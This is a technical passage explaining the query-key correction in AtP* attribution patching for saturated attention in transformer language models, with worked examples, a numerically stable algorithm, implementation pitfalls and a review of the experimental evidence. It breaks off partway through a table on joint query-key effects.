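Patching the query causes both of the score changes that patching the two keys causes separately. The plain estimates for the keys, −0.07 and −0.04, add up to the query's −0.12, apart from rounding. The corrected estimates for the keys, −1.65 and −1.49, add up to −3.14, while the query's is −2.98. They differ because once the first position has lost its attention, raising the second score has less attention left to move.

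Plain attribution patching gives a row's contribution for a key as $\alpha_t\,\Delta s_t\,(g_t - b)$. The QK fix keeps the factor $g_t - b$ and replaces $\alpha_t\,\Delta s_t$ with $c_t$, which always has the same sign as the factor it replaces. Within one row, the fix can therefore change the size of a key's contribution but not its sign. The scaling differs from row to row, so a key's total over all rows can change sign. A query's estimate can change sign even though it covers only one row, because patching a query changes several scores at once.

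The fix can also lower an estimate. Plain attribution patching can overestimate effects when attention starts out evenly split. Recomputing the weights removes these overestimates because the recomputed weights always stay between 0 and 1.

### Keeping the arithmetic stable

The query calculation subtracts one set of attention weights from another, so small rounding errors in the weights cause only small errors in the estimate. The shortcut for keys divides by $1-\alpha_t$, which is close to zero for the dominant key in a saturated row, the kind of row the fix is meant to handle. If $\alpha_t$ rounds to exactly 1, the division fails. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens once the dominant score is about 17 above the log-sum-exp of the other scores. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format commonly used for large models, it happens at a gap of about 6, when the weight passes roughly 0.998.

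The published algorithm avoids this by working with logarithms. For each row, it takes the clean scores $a_t$, the patched scores $a_t^{\text{patch}}$ and the gradients $g_t$, and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the log of each clean weight, $\ell_t$. Subtracting the largest score in the row before taking exponentials keeps them from overflowing.
2. Compute each position's log-odds, $d_t = \ell_t - \log(1-e^{\ell_t})$. For the dominant position, compute it directly from the scores instead, as the dominant score minus the log of the sum of the other exponentials. This never requires subtracting a weight from 1.
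3. Add the score change to the log-odds and apply the log of the sigmoid. The result is the log of the patched weight, $\ell_t^{\text{patch}}$.
4. Let $\Delta\ell_t = \ell_t^{\text{patch}} - \ell_t$ and compute $c_t$ with one of two formulas, depending on whether the weight rises or falls:

$$c_t = \begin{cases} \exp\!\big(d_t + \Delta\ell_t + \log(1-e^{-\Delta\ell_t})\big) & \text{if } \Delta\ell_t > 0 \\[4pt] -\exp\!\big(d_t + \log(1-e^{\Delta\ell_t})\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

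5. Multiply $c_t$ by $g_t - b$.

The two formulas are algebraically equal. Using both keeps the exponential inside the logarithm from exceeding 1, whereas the first formula alone would overflow when a weight falls from near 1 to almost 0.

For the first key in the example, the log-odds are $6 - \log 2 = 5.31$. Subtracting 6 gives −0.69, whose sigmoid is one third, as before.

These steps compute $c_t$ accurately, but $g_t - b$ can still lose precision. For a dominant key, $b$ is almost equal to $g_t$, and $c_t$ is very large. Suppose the clean scores are 20, 0 and 0, with the same gradients as before, and the patch lowers the first score to 0. The correct contribution is −1.67, but in 32-bit arithmetic $b$ rounds to exactly 2, so $g_1 - b$ and the computed contribution are both zero, which is the false negative that the fix was meant to remove.

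The version with $\bar{g}_{\text{others}}$ avoids this problem, provided the code averages the other positions' gradients directly instead of deriving the average from $b$. Only the dominant key in each row needs this direct average. It takes one more pass over the row, so the total work remains $O(T^2)$. Higher precision also helps, but only up to a larger score gap.

Two other cases need separate handling:

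- **The first position:** Its only attention weight is always 1, so the log-odds are infinite. The code can set the contribution to zero.
- **Later positions:** Models usually stop a query from attending to later tokens by adding negative infinity to those scores. Subtracting one such score from another gives an undefined value, which then spreads to any sum that includes it. The code should therefore take score differences before it applies the mask, and set the contributions of later positions to zero.

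### What the fix costs

The QK fix reuses the runs from plain attribution patching. It adds one set of attention calculations for the noise queries with the clean keys, and another for the clean queries with the noise keys. Kramár and colleagues estimate that each set takes at most about as much compute as the attention calculation in a forward pass. Since a forward pass also includes the MLPs, the fix adds less compute than two forward passes.

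The fix raises the total compute from the equivalent of about four forward passes to less than six, enough to cover every query and key in the model. On the 15-token drink prompt, Pythia-410M has 11,520 query and key nodes, so patching them one by one would take 11,520 forward passes.

The fix repeats its extra computation for each prompt pair, so it adds fewer than 240 forward passes for the 120 pairs in the name-completion set. GradDrop, the other part of AtP\*, changes only the gradients, so a run that uses both can compute the changes in attention weights once and reuse them.

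Memory can be a tighter limit than compute. A full set of attention weights for Pythia-410M on 1,024 tokens contains about 400 million numbers, or 1.6 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The fix also needs the patched scores and the gradients, each of which is the same size. Processing one layer at a time reduces each of the three to about 67 megabytes.

### Getting the weights out of the attention code

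The fix needs attention weights, but fast attention code may never store them or their gradients for researchers to read. *FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a widely used method that computes attention in blocks, keeps only the output and some summary statistics, and recomputes the weights block by block during the backward pass. *Attn-QAT* (2026), which trains models to use 4-bit attention, confirms that the full matrix of weights never exists in memory during the forward pass.

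The simplest solution is to switch to slower code that builds the whole attention matrix. Hugging Face's Transformers library uses PyTorch's optimised attention function by default, but users can choose another, including the basic version, "eager" (*Attention backends*). Setting `output_attentions=True` returns the weights after the softmax, with one array per layer (*Transformers documentation*). The key algorithm also needs the scores from before the softmax. Recomputing these from the queries and keys is safer than recovering them from weights that may have rounded to 1.

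Users can also write their own attention function that returns the weights. Hugging Face warns that they must then register a matching mask function, because otherwise the library passes no mask. Unless the custom function applies a causal mask itself, queries could attend to later tokens without any error message, and the resulting estimates would describe a model that behaves differently from the original.

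It is also possible to keep the fast code and calculate what is missing afterwards. The values and the gradient at the head output are enough to compute each $g_{ij}$, and the average $b$ is simpler still:

$$b_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j \cdot \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = z_i \cdot \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

The clean weights come from the clean queries and keys. This method requires only the queries, keys, values and head outputs from the clean run, the gradient at the head outputs, and the queries and keys from the noise run. It still has to compute the attention matrices, but it can do so one head at a time.

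*Attn-QAT* notes that standard attention code runs the softmax in 32-bit arithmetic to avoid numerical instability, even when the inputs have lower precision. The recomputed softmax should also use 32-bit arithmetic, however the weights are recomputed. Otherwise, the difference between the clean and patched weights would include rounding differences unrelated to the patch.

### Rotated, normalised and capped scores

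The formulas above assume that the score is just the scaled dot product of the query and key. Many models apply other steps between those vectors and the softmax, and the recalculation has to include them all.

Pythia and most recent language models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. A patch replaces a vector with one from the same position in the other prompt. Both vectors have the same rotation, so storing them before or after rotation gives the same estimate. But multiplying a rotated query by an unrotated key gives meaningless scores. Padding that shifts one prompt relative to the other can also cause errors, because a vector stored after rotation then has the wrong angle for its new position.

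Some models also normalise each query and key to a standard size before taking the dot product. If the node is the vector before normalisation, the score is not linear in it, even when only one of the two vectors changes. Recomputing the normalisation along with the softmax also removes the error from this nonlinearity.

Score capping adds another flat region. Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, passes each attention score through a function that keeps it between −50 and 50:

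$$\tilde{s} = 50\,\tanh(s/50)$$

Suppose a patch lowers a score from 80 to 20 before capping. The capped score falls from 46.1 to 19.0, a change of 27.1 instead of 60. The slope of the cap at 80 is only 0.15, so a plain gradient would shrink to 0.15 of its size before it reached the uncapped score. Capping acts on each score separately, so a patched key still changes just one score per row, and the shortcut for keys still works as long as both the clean and patched scores are capped.

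### Keys shared between heads

In the Pythia models, each head has its own keys, so the sum for a key covers the queries of one head. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share the same keys and values. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) examines a model that processes both images and text. Each set of keys in that model serves four heads, so its 1,152 heads share 288 sets of keys.

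A key node can therefore be defined in two ways. It can be the shared key itself, and replacing that changes the attention of all four heads, so its estimate is the sum of their four contributions. It can also be the key as a single head uses it. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* uses this second definition, recomputing one head's scores with the replacement keys while the other three heads in the group keep the originals.

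The two definitions can rank keys differently. If the four heads contribute 0.9, −0.8, 0 and 0, the shared key gets an estimate of 0.1, the sum of the four, while two of the single-head keys get estimates of 0.9 and −0.8. The shared key is the natural choice for finding which stored vectors matter, and the single-head key is the natural choice for finding which head uses the information.

The choice may be built into the software without the user noticing. According to *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library, creates a separate copy of the key and value weights for each query head, so patching one copy affects only one head. That paper's experiments avoid the issue by patching head outputs, but a study of where heads attend can't do this. Verification has to use the same definition as the estimate. Otherwise, the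 two may disagree only because they measure different things.

### Working without official code

Zhang and Wang found no official implementation of AtP\* and wrote their own from the paper. They say its query-key fix "linearizes the softmax backward pass", but plain attribution patching already treats the softmax as linear, and the published fix is designed to avoid that. If their code matches their description, their results for AtP\* don't measure the published query-key fix.

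The GitHub repository atp_star is an unofficial implementation of Kramár and colleagues' method. Its task list includes the QK fix, the fast key algorithm and support for models other than GPT-2. Users may want to check which key method it runs, since the direct one becomes very slow on long prompts.

The fix is exact for some metrics, which makes new code easy to test. One such metric is $u \cdot z_i$, the dot product of a fixed vector $u$ with one head's output $z_i$ at position $i$. With the values unchanged, this metric is linear in the attention weights, so the QK estimate for that head's query at position $i$ should equal the true effect from activation patching, apart from rounding. For keys, using the sum of $u \cdot z_i$ over all positions as the metric also tests the sum over rows. A mismatch points to an error in the code, such as a missing scale factor, a wrong mask, mismatched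 rotations or uncapped scores.

This test should include some rows with score gaps of 20 or more, where the dominant weight rounds to 1. An implementation can pass on rows with moderate scores and still return zero for a dominant key in a heavily saturated row. A short prompt also makes it practical to compare the fast key method with the direct $O(T^3)$ calculation, which uses the same gradients and should give the same answer for any metric.

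## How much the fix recovers

The QK fix is exact when the metric is linear in the attention weights. This is rarely true in a trained model, so only experiments can show how many missed queries and keys the fix recovers. The main evidence comes from Kramár and colleagues, who compared the estimated rankings with the true rankings from activation patching. The fix removed many of the false negatives among queries and keys. In the case they plot in most detail, it also accounts for most of the improvement from AtP\*. They plot these results but give no single percentage of false negatives recovered.

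### Models and prompts

The experiments use four Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. Kramár and colleagues rank attention nodes and neurons separately because they expect the two kinds to differ in effect size. Only the results for attention nodes show how well the QK fix works.

The metric is the negative log probability of the right next token. This may make the test slightly harder for attribution patching than a popular alternative, the logit difference, which is the difference between the model's raw scores for a right and a wrong token before the final softmax. The logit difference is linear in those scores, which might favour a linear approximation such as attribution patching.

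| Test | Clean prompt (right next token) | Noise prompt | Pairs | Nodes in the cost comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CITY-PP | City: Barcelona, Country: (Spain) | City: Beijing, Country: | 1 | Neurons |
| IOI-PP | The drink prompt, with Michael giving (Jessica) | The same, with Ashley giving | 1 | Attention nodes |
| RAND-PP | A random text about a festival (think) | An unrelated text about rules | 1 | Both, separately |
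| IOI | Drink prompts built from six names | The same, with a third person giving | 120 | Attention nodes |
| A-AN | Prompts that call for "a" | Prompts that call for "an" | 100 | Neurons |

"PP" stands for prompt pair and "IOI" for indirect object identification, the usual term for the name-completion task. The 120 IOI pairs use every ordered choice of three names from six (6 × 5 × 4). The most detailed ranking of attention nodes is also for CITY-PP, although the comparison of compute for that pair covers only neurons.

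The prompt pairs differ in how many nodes can have an effect when patched. In IOI-PP, the two inputs differ at one token, the 11th of 15. Pythia-12B has 36 layers of 40 heads, so it has 86,400 attention nodes on this prompt. Only the 28,800 at the last five positions can have a nonzero effect.

In RAND-PP, the two prompts differ in every token after the start marker. Kramár and colleagues included this pair because the others might be unusually favorable to attribution patching. When the noise prompt changes only one name, most of the computation stays the same, so the effects may be easier to approximate than with an unrelated noise prompt, which disturbs far more of the network.

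### Two ways to score an estimate

The simplest comparison plots each node's true rank against its estimated rank. A perfect estimate would put every node on the diagonal, and false negatives lie far from it.

Kramár and colleagues call their main measure, the number of forward passes needed to verify the true top $K$ nodes, the cost of verified recall. If $r(n)$ is the estimated rank of node $n$, and $C_{\text{est}}$ is the cost of computing the estimates, then

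$$C(K) = C_{\text{est}} + \max_{n\, \in\, \text{true top } K} r(n)$$

The important node with the worst estimated rank therefore determines how many forward passes are needed. Suppose that four of the five most important nodes are among the first 10 in the estimated ranking, and the fifth is 9,000th. If computing the estimates takes the equivalent of 4 forward passes, finding the top four takes at most 14 passes, but finding the top five takes 9,004. Finding the top $K$ for any larger $K$ also takes at least 9,004, because the set still includes the missed node. If the QK fix moved that node up to 50th, and the others stayed in the first 10, finding the top five would take 56 passes, including 2 for the fix itself.

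To compare many models at a glance, Kramár and colleagues divide each cost by $K$, the cost of a perfect ranking, and take a weighted geometric mean:

$$\text{relative cost} = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}\,\log\frac{C(K)}{K}}{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}}\right)$$

A perfect score is 1. The weight $1/K$ gives roughly equal importance to the top 10 nodes, the next 90 and the next 900, so missing a high-ranked node worsens the score much more than missing a low-ranked one. If the sum runs to $K = 1{,}000$, a miss at true rank 5 raises the cost at values of $K$ that carry 72% of the total weight, compared with 9% for a miss at true rank 500.

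Both measures avoid relying on a single "percentage recovered", which would depend on how many exact patches a researcher can run. For example, if the fix moves an important query from 9,000th to 600th in the ranking, a researcher who can verify the top 1,000 nodes will now find it, but one who can verify only the top 500 will still miss it.

### Queries and keys in the true ranking

The clearest evidence for the fix is the CITY-PP ranking on Pythia-12B. Kramár and colleagues plot the attention nodes with plain attribution patching, with the QK fix, and with the QK fix plus GradDrop. Plain attribution patching produces many pronounced false negatives, especially among queries and keys.

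The AtP* paper colours each query and key by the largest change in attention weight that patching it causes at any position. Many of the false negatives are queries and keys that strongly change attention when patched. The paper takes this as a sign that saturated attention caused the misses.

A large shift in attention doesn't by itself show saturation, because the shift can also start from a row where attention is evenly split. From an even split, though, the gradient tends to overestimate the shift, as in the two-position example. A node that shifts attention strongly but gets a low estimate is therefore more likely to have started on a flat part of the softmax. The other possibility is that the shift was estimated well but its later effects nearly cancelled in the estimate.

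The effect of the fix helps to distinguish these explanations. If the fix moves a query or key far up the ranking, the node probably ranked low because attribution patching treats the head's own softmax as linear, since that is all the fix changes. The fix substantially reduces the number of false negatives, and adding GradDrop makes a smaller difference.

The plots measure the total benefit of recomputing the softmax. Correcting for saturated attention is probably the largest part of that benefit, but the fix also helps with ignored keys in rows where attention is spread out. This comparison doesn't show how many of the recovered nodes belong to heads with one dominant position.

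### The saving in forward passes

Kramár and colleagues measure the cost of finding attention nodes on IOI-PP, RAND-PP and the 120 IOI pairs, in all four models. Besides the versions of attribution patching, they test several ways of searching without gradients:

- **Iterative search** patches nodes one at a time in random order. With many prompt pairs, it can use early results to decide which nodes to test next.
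- **Blocks** patches fixed groups of nodes together, then tests the members of the groups with the largest effects.
- **Hierarchical search** does the same with groups nested inside larger groups.
- **Subsampling** patches many random sets of nodes and compares the results with and without each node.

Attribution patching clearly outperformed all of these, and AtP\* improved on it. If anything, the comparison favored the alternatives, because attribution patching and AtP\* have no settings to tune. For subsampling, blocks and hierarchical search, Kramár and colleagues tried several settings, such as block sizes from 2 to 250, and kept whichever needed the least compute.

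AtP\* still misses some important nodes, as shown by the compute needed to find all of the top $K$, which rises sharply if even one of them has a very low estimate. These misses largely stop mattering when Kramár and colleagues ask for only 90% of the top $K$, so they must be a small minority. AtP\* may already be good enough for finding most of the important components, but the remaining misses matter to someone who needs to know that no important query is missing.

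On RAND-PP, attribution patching and AtP\* were only somewhat less effective than on the cleaner pairs. This result is useful because many behaviours lack a carefully matched noise prompt, but it comes from a single pair of texts, and Kramár and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

Attribution patching also worked well on the 120 IOI pairs, especially with the QK fix. But averaging over pairs changes which nodes count as important. For example, a key might matter only when the right answer is "David", which is true of 20 of the 120 pairs. If its true effect is 0.6 on those pairs and zero on the rest, its average effect is 0.1. Kramár and colleagues saw a few nodes that responded to one name in this way. A method can therefore rank nodes well by average effect and still miss one that is essential for a particular name.

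### How far the results extend

The prompts used to test attention nodes all have 15 tokens or fewer, so these experiments don't show how often ignored keys matter on long prompts, where many positions share the attention, or how many of them the fix recovers. The experiments also use few prompt pairs, because finding the true ranking takes one forward pass per attention node. For one 15-token pair in Pythia-12B, that is 86,400 passes.

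The results are about rankings. Kramár and colleagues do not report how close the corrected estimates come to the true effect sizes, or how many false positives each method produces. A query that moves from 9,000th to 20th may still have an estimate that is twice or half its true effect. This matters little if exact patching follows, but the experiments don't show that the corrected estimates are accurate measures of effect size.

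Kramár and colleagues expect the results to hold for other language models, but say they can't rule out different behaviour in the largest models or in those with unusual designs. Pythia models also lack some now-common features, such as keys shared between heads, so the results don't show how many false negatives the fix would remove in models with those features.

### What GradDrop adds

GradDrop is meant for nodes whose direct effect on the output and indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel. A small error in either effect can then make the estimated total far too small. GradDrop runs the backward pass once per layer, each time zeroing the gradient through that layer's output, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates with a small rescaling.

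For example, suppose a node has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient gives −10 for the indirect effect, the two cancel and the estimate is zero. Dropping a layer that carries much of the indirect effect breaks the cancellation and gives the node a large estimate.

Effects can cancel at any node, including neurons, which the QK fix doesn't affect. On CITY-PP, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that plain attribution patching had missed most badly. To check that cancellation had caused these misses, Kramár and colleagues divided each node's direct effect by its total effect. For three of the neurons with the largest corrections, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, against a median of 0.77 among nodes with any direct effect. The two high ratios fit the explanation well. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so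 any cancellation must have been between different indirect paths.

GradDrop takes more compute than the QK fix, which adds fewer than two forward passes. On Pythia-12B, GradDrop adds 36 backward passes, equivalent to about 72 forward passes if each backward pass counts as two. Reusing intermediate results can roughly halve this.

The higher starting cost can make AtP\* look worse in the summary scores. Suppose two methods both rank the top 1,000 nodes perfectly, but one needs 6 forward passes up front and the other needs 78. Their relative costs are about 1.8 and 6.2. Kramár and colleagues warn that AtP\* can look worse than the QK fix alone on this measure while avoiding more false negatives. The curves of cost against $K$ are therefore a better guide for anyone who plans to verify hundreds of nodes, since 72 extra passes matter much less at that scale.

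GradDrop is less useful when the ranking covers many prompt pairs. Whether two effects cancel tends to depend on the prompt, so a node that gets a low estimate on one pair often gets a reasonable one on others. Saturation may be more persistent, because a head can attend to the first token on every prompt in a set. This would explain why the query-key fix remains useful on the IOI pairs while GradDrop becomes much less useful.

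The advice from Kramár and colleagues follows the same pattern:

| What the researcher wants to rank | Recommended method |
|---|---|
| Attention nodes or neurons on one prompt pair | AtP\* (the QK fix and GradDrop) |
| Attention nodes over many prompt pairs | Attribution patching with the QK fix only |
| Neurons over many prompt pairs | Plain attribution patching |

The AtP* paper includes the QK fix in both of its recommendations for attention nodes. For whole layers or groups of layers, it suggests that ordinary activation patching may be better, because there are fewer of these components to test and replacing one makes a larger change, which a gradient may approximate poorly.

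### Patching clean values into the noise prompt

In their main experiments, Kramár and colleagues put noise values into the clean run. They also tried the opposite direction, often called denoising, on the 120 IOI pairs in Pythia-12B. AtP\* ranked the nodes noticeably less well there, and they report no satisfactory explanation. Changing the metric in the original direction made little difference.

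Saturation in the patched head's own softmax is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the QK fix recomputes the attention weights exactly, whichever run supplies the gradient. The problem could lie in later parts of the network, where AtP\* still relies on that gradient, or in effects that cancel.

The true effects also differ between the two directions. If the behaviour needs several nodes at once, many true effects would be small in this direction, so small errors could easily reorder them. This is a guess that the published results don't test.

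Anyone who patches in this direction, as Nanda's post mostly does, can still apply the QK fix, but it may not work as well as it does in the main experiments.

### Later tests of AtP\*

Zhang and Wang compared AtP\* with plain attribution patching on Pythia-410M, using 20 prompts and their own reimplementation. They measured the error in the estimated effects rather than the ranking:

| Components | Plain attribution patching | Their version of AtP\* |
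|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.4% (3.6 to 5.2) | 2.9% (2.2 to 3.6) |
| Neurons before their activation function | 35.2% (31.1 to 39.3) | 33.8% (29.8 to 37.8) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The error on heads fell by about a third, while the intervals for neurons overlap almost completely. In the same table, the second-order method that Zhang and Wang propose has an error of 1.0% on heads. These figures provide very little evidence about the QK fix, though a reader could take them to mean that AtP\* helps only modestly.

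The main problem is that Zhang and Wang score the output of each head, and the published QK fix doesn't change those scores. The improvement from 4.4% to 2.9% must therefore come from GradDrop or from a difference in the reimplementation.

Zhang and Wang's version of AtP\* probably differs from the original, because their descriptions of both halves don't match it. They describe the QK fix as linearising the softmax, which the original does not do. They describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components "whose activation region changes under perturbation", but the original drops every layer in turn, whether or not anything in it changes region.

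The compute they report also suggests that they didn't run GradDrop as published. Their table lists the same compute for AtP\* as for plain attribution patching. Pythia-410M has 24 layers, so the original GradDrop would need 24 extra backward passes, or about half that with reuse.

The neuron result has a simpler explanation. Zhang and Wang take each neuron's value before its activation function, so the estimate has to pass through that nonlinear function. Kramár and colleagues deliberately take the value afterwards, where the metric is closer to linear. In the same model, Zhang and Wang report a much lower plain attribution patching error, 4.3%, for neurons after the activation function. Neither half of AtP\* recomputes a neuron's activation function, so there was little reason to expect AtP\* to improve the neuron estimates much. Zhang and Wang also say that they restrict their AtP\* comparisons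 to attention heads, so it is unclear what the neuron result represents.

An error figure for all heads is also a poor way to detect a rare miss. Pythia-410M has 384 heads, and a method could estimate nearly all of them well while missing one that matters. Testing the QK fix requires comparing results for individual queries and keys, especially those with the largest true effects.

A later experiment by Zhang and colleagues doesn't fill this gap. They exactly patched up to 256 neurons in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B and kept the plain estimates for the rest. They compared choosing those neurons with AtP\* to choosing them by their plain estimates. The remaining error was 1.286% with AtP\* and 1.292% without it on name completion, 1.721% and 1.725% on factual completion, and 0.898% and 0.909% on subject-verb agreement.

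These differences are tiny, and AtP\* took longer on all three tasks. The result suggests that GradDrop adds little when choosing neurons to verify on these tasks, at least by this measure. It gives no information about the QK fix, because AtP\* doesn't use that fix to estimate a neuron's effect.

No independent study seems to have repeated the ranking experiment on individual queries and keys. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite the finding that attribution patching misses saturated attention, but they don't test the correction. The evidence that the fix recovers missed queries and keys in trained models therefore comes almost entirely from the original Pythia experiments. Tanyel and Ayvaz also note that a 2025 survey by Sharkey and colleagues lists the adequacy of the first-order approximation as an open problem.

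A small replication would need little compute. On IOI-PP, only the last five positions can have nonzero effects, which leaves 7,680 attention nodes in Pythia-410M. Half of these are queries and keys, so measuring their true effects would take 3,840 forward passes. A researcher could then compare the ranks of these nodes with and without the fix. The unofficial code in *atp star* could be a starting point.

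## What the fix still leaves to the gradient

The QK fix replaces the gradient only at the softmax of the head that contains the patched query or key. Every other step in AtP\* still relies on gradients. An earlier neuron that acts by changing a saturated head's key can therefore get an estimate near zero, even when the key's own estimate is accurate.

### Earlier nodes that act through a saturated head

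For a neuron $n$, AtP\* still multiplies the change in activation by the gradient $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial n$. Kramár and colleagues write this gradient as a sum over all the paths from the node to the output, where each path goes through some of the later layers and skips the rest. The part of the neuron's estimate that runs through one later head's key at position $t$ is

$$\hat{I}_{\text{path}}(n) = \sum_{i \ge t} \alpha_{it}\,(g_{it} - \bar{g}_i)\,\Delta s_{it}$$

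where $\Delta s_{it}$ is the first-order change that the neuron's patch causes in the attention score. This is the plain attribution patching formula for a key, and it vanishes in a saturated row for the same reason. The fix gives the key a better estimate but doesn't alter the backward pass, which still sends a near-zero gradient to every node before the key.

The earlier row with scores of 6, 0 and 0 and weight gradients of 2, −1 and 0 shows what happens. Suppose that a neuron at the first position has an activation of 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the noise prompt, and that each unit of activation adds 2 to the first attention score. Ignoring the normalisation step before the head, patching the neuron has these effects:

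1. The neuron stops writing its output direction into the residual stream at the first position.
2. The later head computes a different key from that residual stream.
3. The clean query's score with this key falls from 6 to 0.
4. The softmax turns weights of 0.995, 0.002 and 0.002 into three weights of one third.
5. If the metric is linear in the weights, it changes by −1.65.

The backward pass starts with useful gradients on the three weights, but the softmax reduces them to a gradient of 0.0123 on the first score. Each unit of activation adds 2 to that score, so the gradient on the neuron is 0.0245. Multiplying by the change of −3 gives an estimate of −0.07, about 22 times too small. The QK fix gives the key an estimate of −1.65, but the neuron's estimate stays at −0.07 even though the neuron caused the whole change in the key.

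The neuron may still rank high if it also affects the output in other ways, such as through the same head's values. It is most likely to be a false negative when most of its effect runs through the key. GradDrop doesn't solve this problem, because it only removes paths from the sum, and removing other paths can't increase the near-zero contribution of the path through the saturated head.

Earlier queries and keys have the same problem. Suppose a query controls what one head copies, and that information becomes part of a second head's key. The fix recomputes the first head's attention weights exactly, but the gradient on those weights passes back through the second head's softmax. If the second head is saturated, the estimate for the first head's query can still be close to zero.

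Language models do use paths like this. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Some heads copy information from "Aunt" to the "Sally" token that follows it. Later heads at the second "Aunt" attend to "Sally", partly because its keys mark it as the name of an aunt or uncle. Removing that information from the keys of a selected set of heads made the model predict generic aunts' names instead.

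Kamath and colleagues' earlier method traced how interpretable features affect one another, but it treated attention weights as fixed. It could show that the model copied "Sally" from the earlier token, but not why the heads attended there. They say this omission made the results useless for many prompts. A saturated softmax has nearly the same effect on attribution patching as fixing the weights, because almost no gradient passes through it.

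However, many changes to earlier activations act mainly through values. Besides their own result from freezing attention weights, Tanyel and Ayvaz cite an experiment in which researchers controlled whether a model refused requests by adding a vector to its activations. Freezing all the attention scores made this only 8.83% less effective. But when Tanyel and Ayvaz swapped only a learned direction in the activations, much of the effect outside the intended route ran through attention weights. How much the paths through attention weights matter therefore depends on the intervention, and none of these experiments measures how many neurons attribution patching misses.

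A researcher can at least start from a key that ranks high after the fix, patch the earlier components that write to its position, and see which ones change the key. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* takes a more targeted approach by finding the low-dimensional features in tokens that cause a head's attention pattern.

### Correcting one connection at a time

Kramár and colleagues describe another version of AtP\* that estimates the effect of each connection, or edge, between two nodes. This version can correct the path from a neuron to a saturated head's key.

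The exact experiment replaces the value of an earlier node, the sender, but lets only one later node, the receiver, respond to the change. Everything between them keeps its clean value. The model then continues from the receiver's new value, without the sender's other effects.

Plain attribution patching estimates this effect as the dot product of the change in what the sender adds to the residual stream and the gradient of the metric at the receiver's input. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that this method underestimates important edges when the metric is locally flat on the clean prompt, as it is when the receiver is the key or query of a saturated head.

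The edge version of the QK fix recomputes the softmax for each sender. For an edge into a key, it works as follows:

1. Compute how the sender's patch changes the residual stream at the key's position.
2. Convert this into a change in the key's score with each clean query that can attend to it.
3. Recompute the attention weights exactly, using the shortcut for keys.
4. Multiply the changes in the weights by their gradients and add up the results.

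In the example, the estimate for the edge from the neuron to the key is now −1.65 instead of −0.07. Edges into queries work the same way, except that all the scores in one row can change.

The correction takes much more compute for edges than for nodes because each sender changes the key differently. A plain edge estimate takes one dot product of length $d_{\text{resid}}$, the width of the residual stream. The corrected estimate needs a score change for every query that can attend to the key, an average of $(T+1)/2$ queries for a prompt of $T$ tokens.

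There are two ways to compute these changes. One first maps the clean queries back into the residual stream, and then takes a dot product of length $d_{\text{resid}}$ for each query. The other first converts the sender's change into a change in the key, which takes $d_{\text{resid}}\,d_{\text{key}}$ multiplications, and then takes shorter dot products of length $d_{\text{key}}$. Choosing the cheaper method multiplies the work on edges into queries and keys by

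$$\min\left(\frac{T+1}{2},\; d_{\text{key}}\left(1+\frac{T+1}{2\,d_{\text{resid}}}\right)\right)$$

Pythia-12B has $d_{\text{resid}} = 5{,}120$ and $d_{\text{key}} = 128$, which gives these multipliers:

| Prompt length in tokens | Working in the residual stream | Converting to a key or query first | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.5 | 128.3 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 129.3 | 50.5 |
| 262 | 131.5 | 131.3 | 131.3 |
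| 1,024 | 512.5 | 140.8 | 140.8 |

The second method becomes cheaper at about 262 tokens, and from then on the multiplier grows slowly.

Pythia-12B has about 3.1 million edges between layers at each token position if each MLP layer counts as one node, and two-thirds of them lead into queries or keys. Computing the plain dot products for all these edges takes about as many multiplications as 1.4 forward passes. The correction raises this to about 10 forward passes on a 20-token prompt and roughly 130 on a 1,024-token prompt. Patching each edge exactly would take about 63 million forward passes on the 20-token prompt.

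Kramár and colleagues leave GradDrop out of their recommended edge version. In a 36-layer model, it would multiply the computation for many edges by up to 18.5. It is also less useful for edges, because effects that cancel in a node's total can show up separately on different edges.

The edge version corrects for the softmax only when the sender's change reaches the query or key directly through the residual stream. If the change first passes through another node, attribution patching still needs gradients to link the steps. Kramár and colleagues calculate how much compute the edge version needs but don't test its accuracy.

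### Flat regions in MLP neurons

MLP neurons can cause similar false negatives. Pythia's neurons use the GELU activation function, which is nearly flat for strongly negative inputs. If patching an earlier node raises a neuron's input from −4 to 2, the neuron's output rises from about 0 to 1.95. But the slope at −4 is −0.0005, so the linear estimate of the change is −0.003, which is about 650 times too small and has the wrong sign.

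The edge version of AtP\* includes a correction for this. It estimates the change in the neuron's input, recomputes the activation function exactly, and multiplies the change in output by the gradient at that output. This takes no extra multiplications if every neuron is its own node. If a whole MLP layer is one node, the correction has to recompute all the layer's neurons for each sender, which takes far more work. But only a small minority of edges lead into MLP layers. Pythia-12B has 120 edges into queries, keys and values for each one. The extra work is still substantial on short prompts, though it barely matters on long ones.

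The node version of AtP\* doesn't include this correction. Using a neuron's value after its activation function avoids the problem only for patches to that neuron, so an earlier node that acts by switching on a later neuron can still get an estimate near zero.

### Effects that need both a query and a key

Some effects appear only when a query and a key change together. The attention score is a product of the two vectors, so replacing both adds a term that neither replacement produces alone:

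$$(q+\Delta q)\cdot(k+\Delta k) - q\cdot k = \Delta q\cdot k + q\cdot\Delta k + \Delta q\cdot\Delta k$$

This example uses an attention row with two positions and leaves out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The clean query is (4, 0) and the noise query is (0, 4). The first key is (1, 1) on both prompts, so its score is 4 with either query. The second key is (0, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 2) on the noise prompt.

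| What the patch replaces | Score at the second position | Weight at the second position |
|---|---|---|
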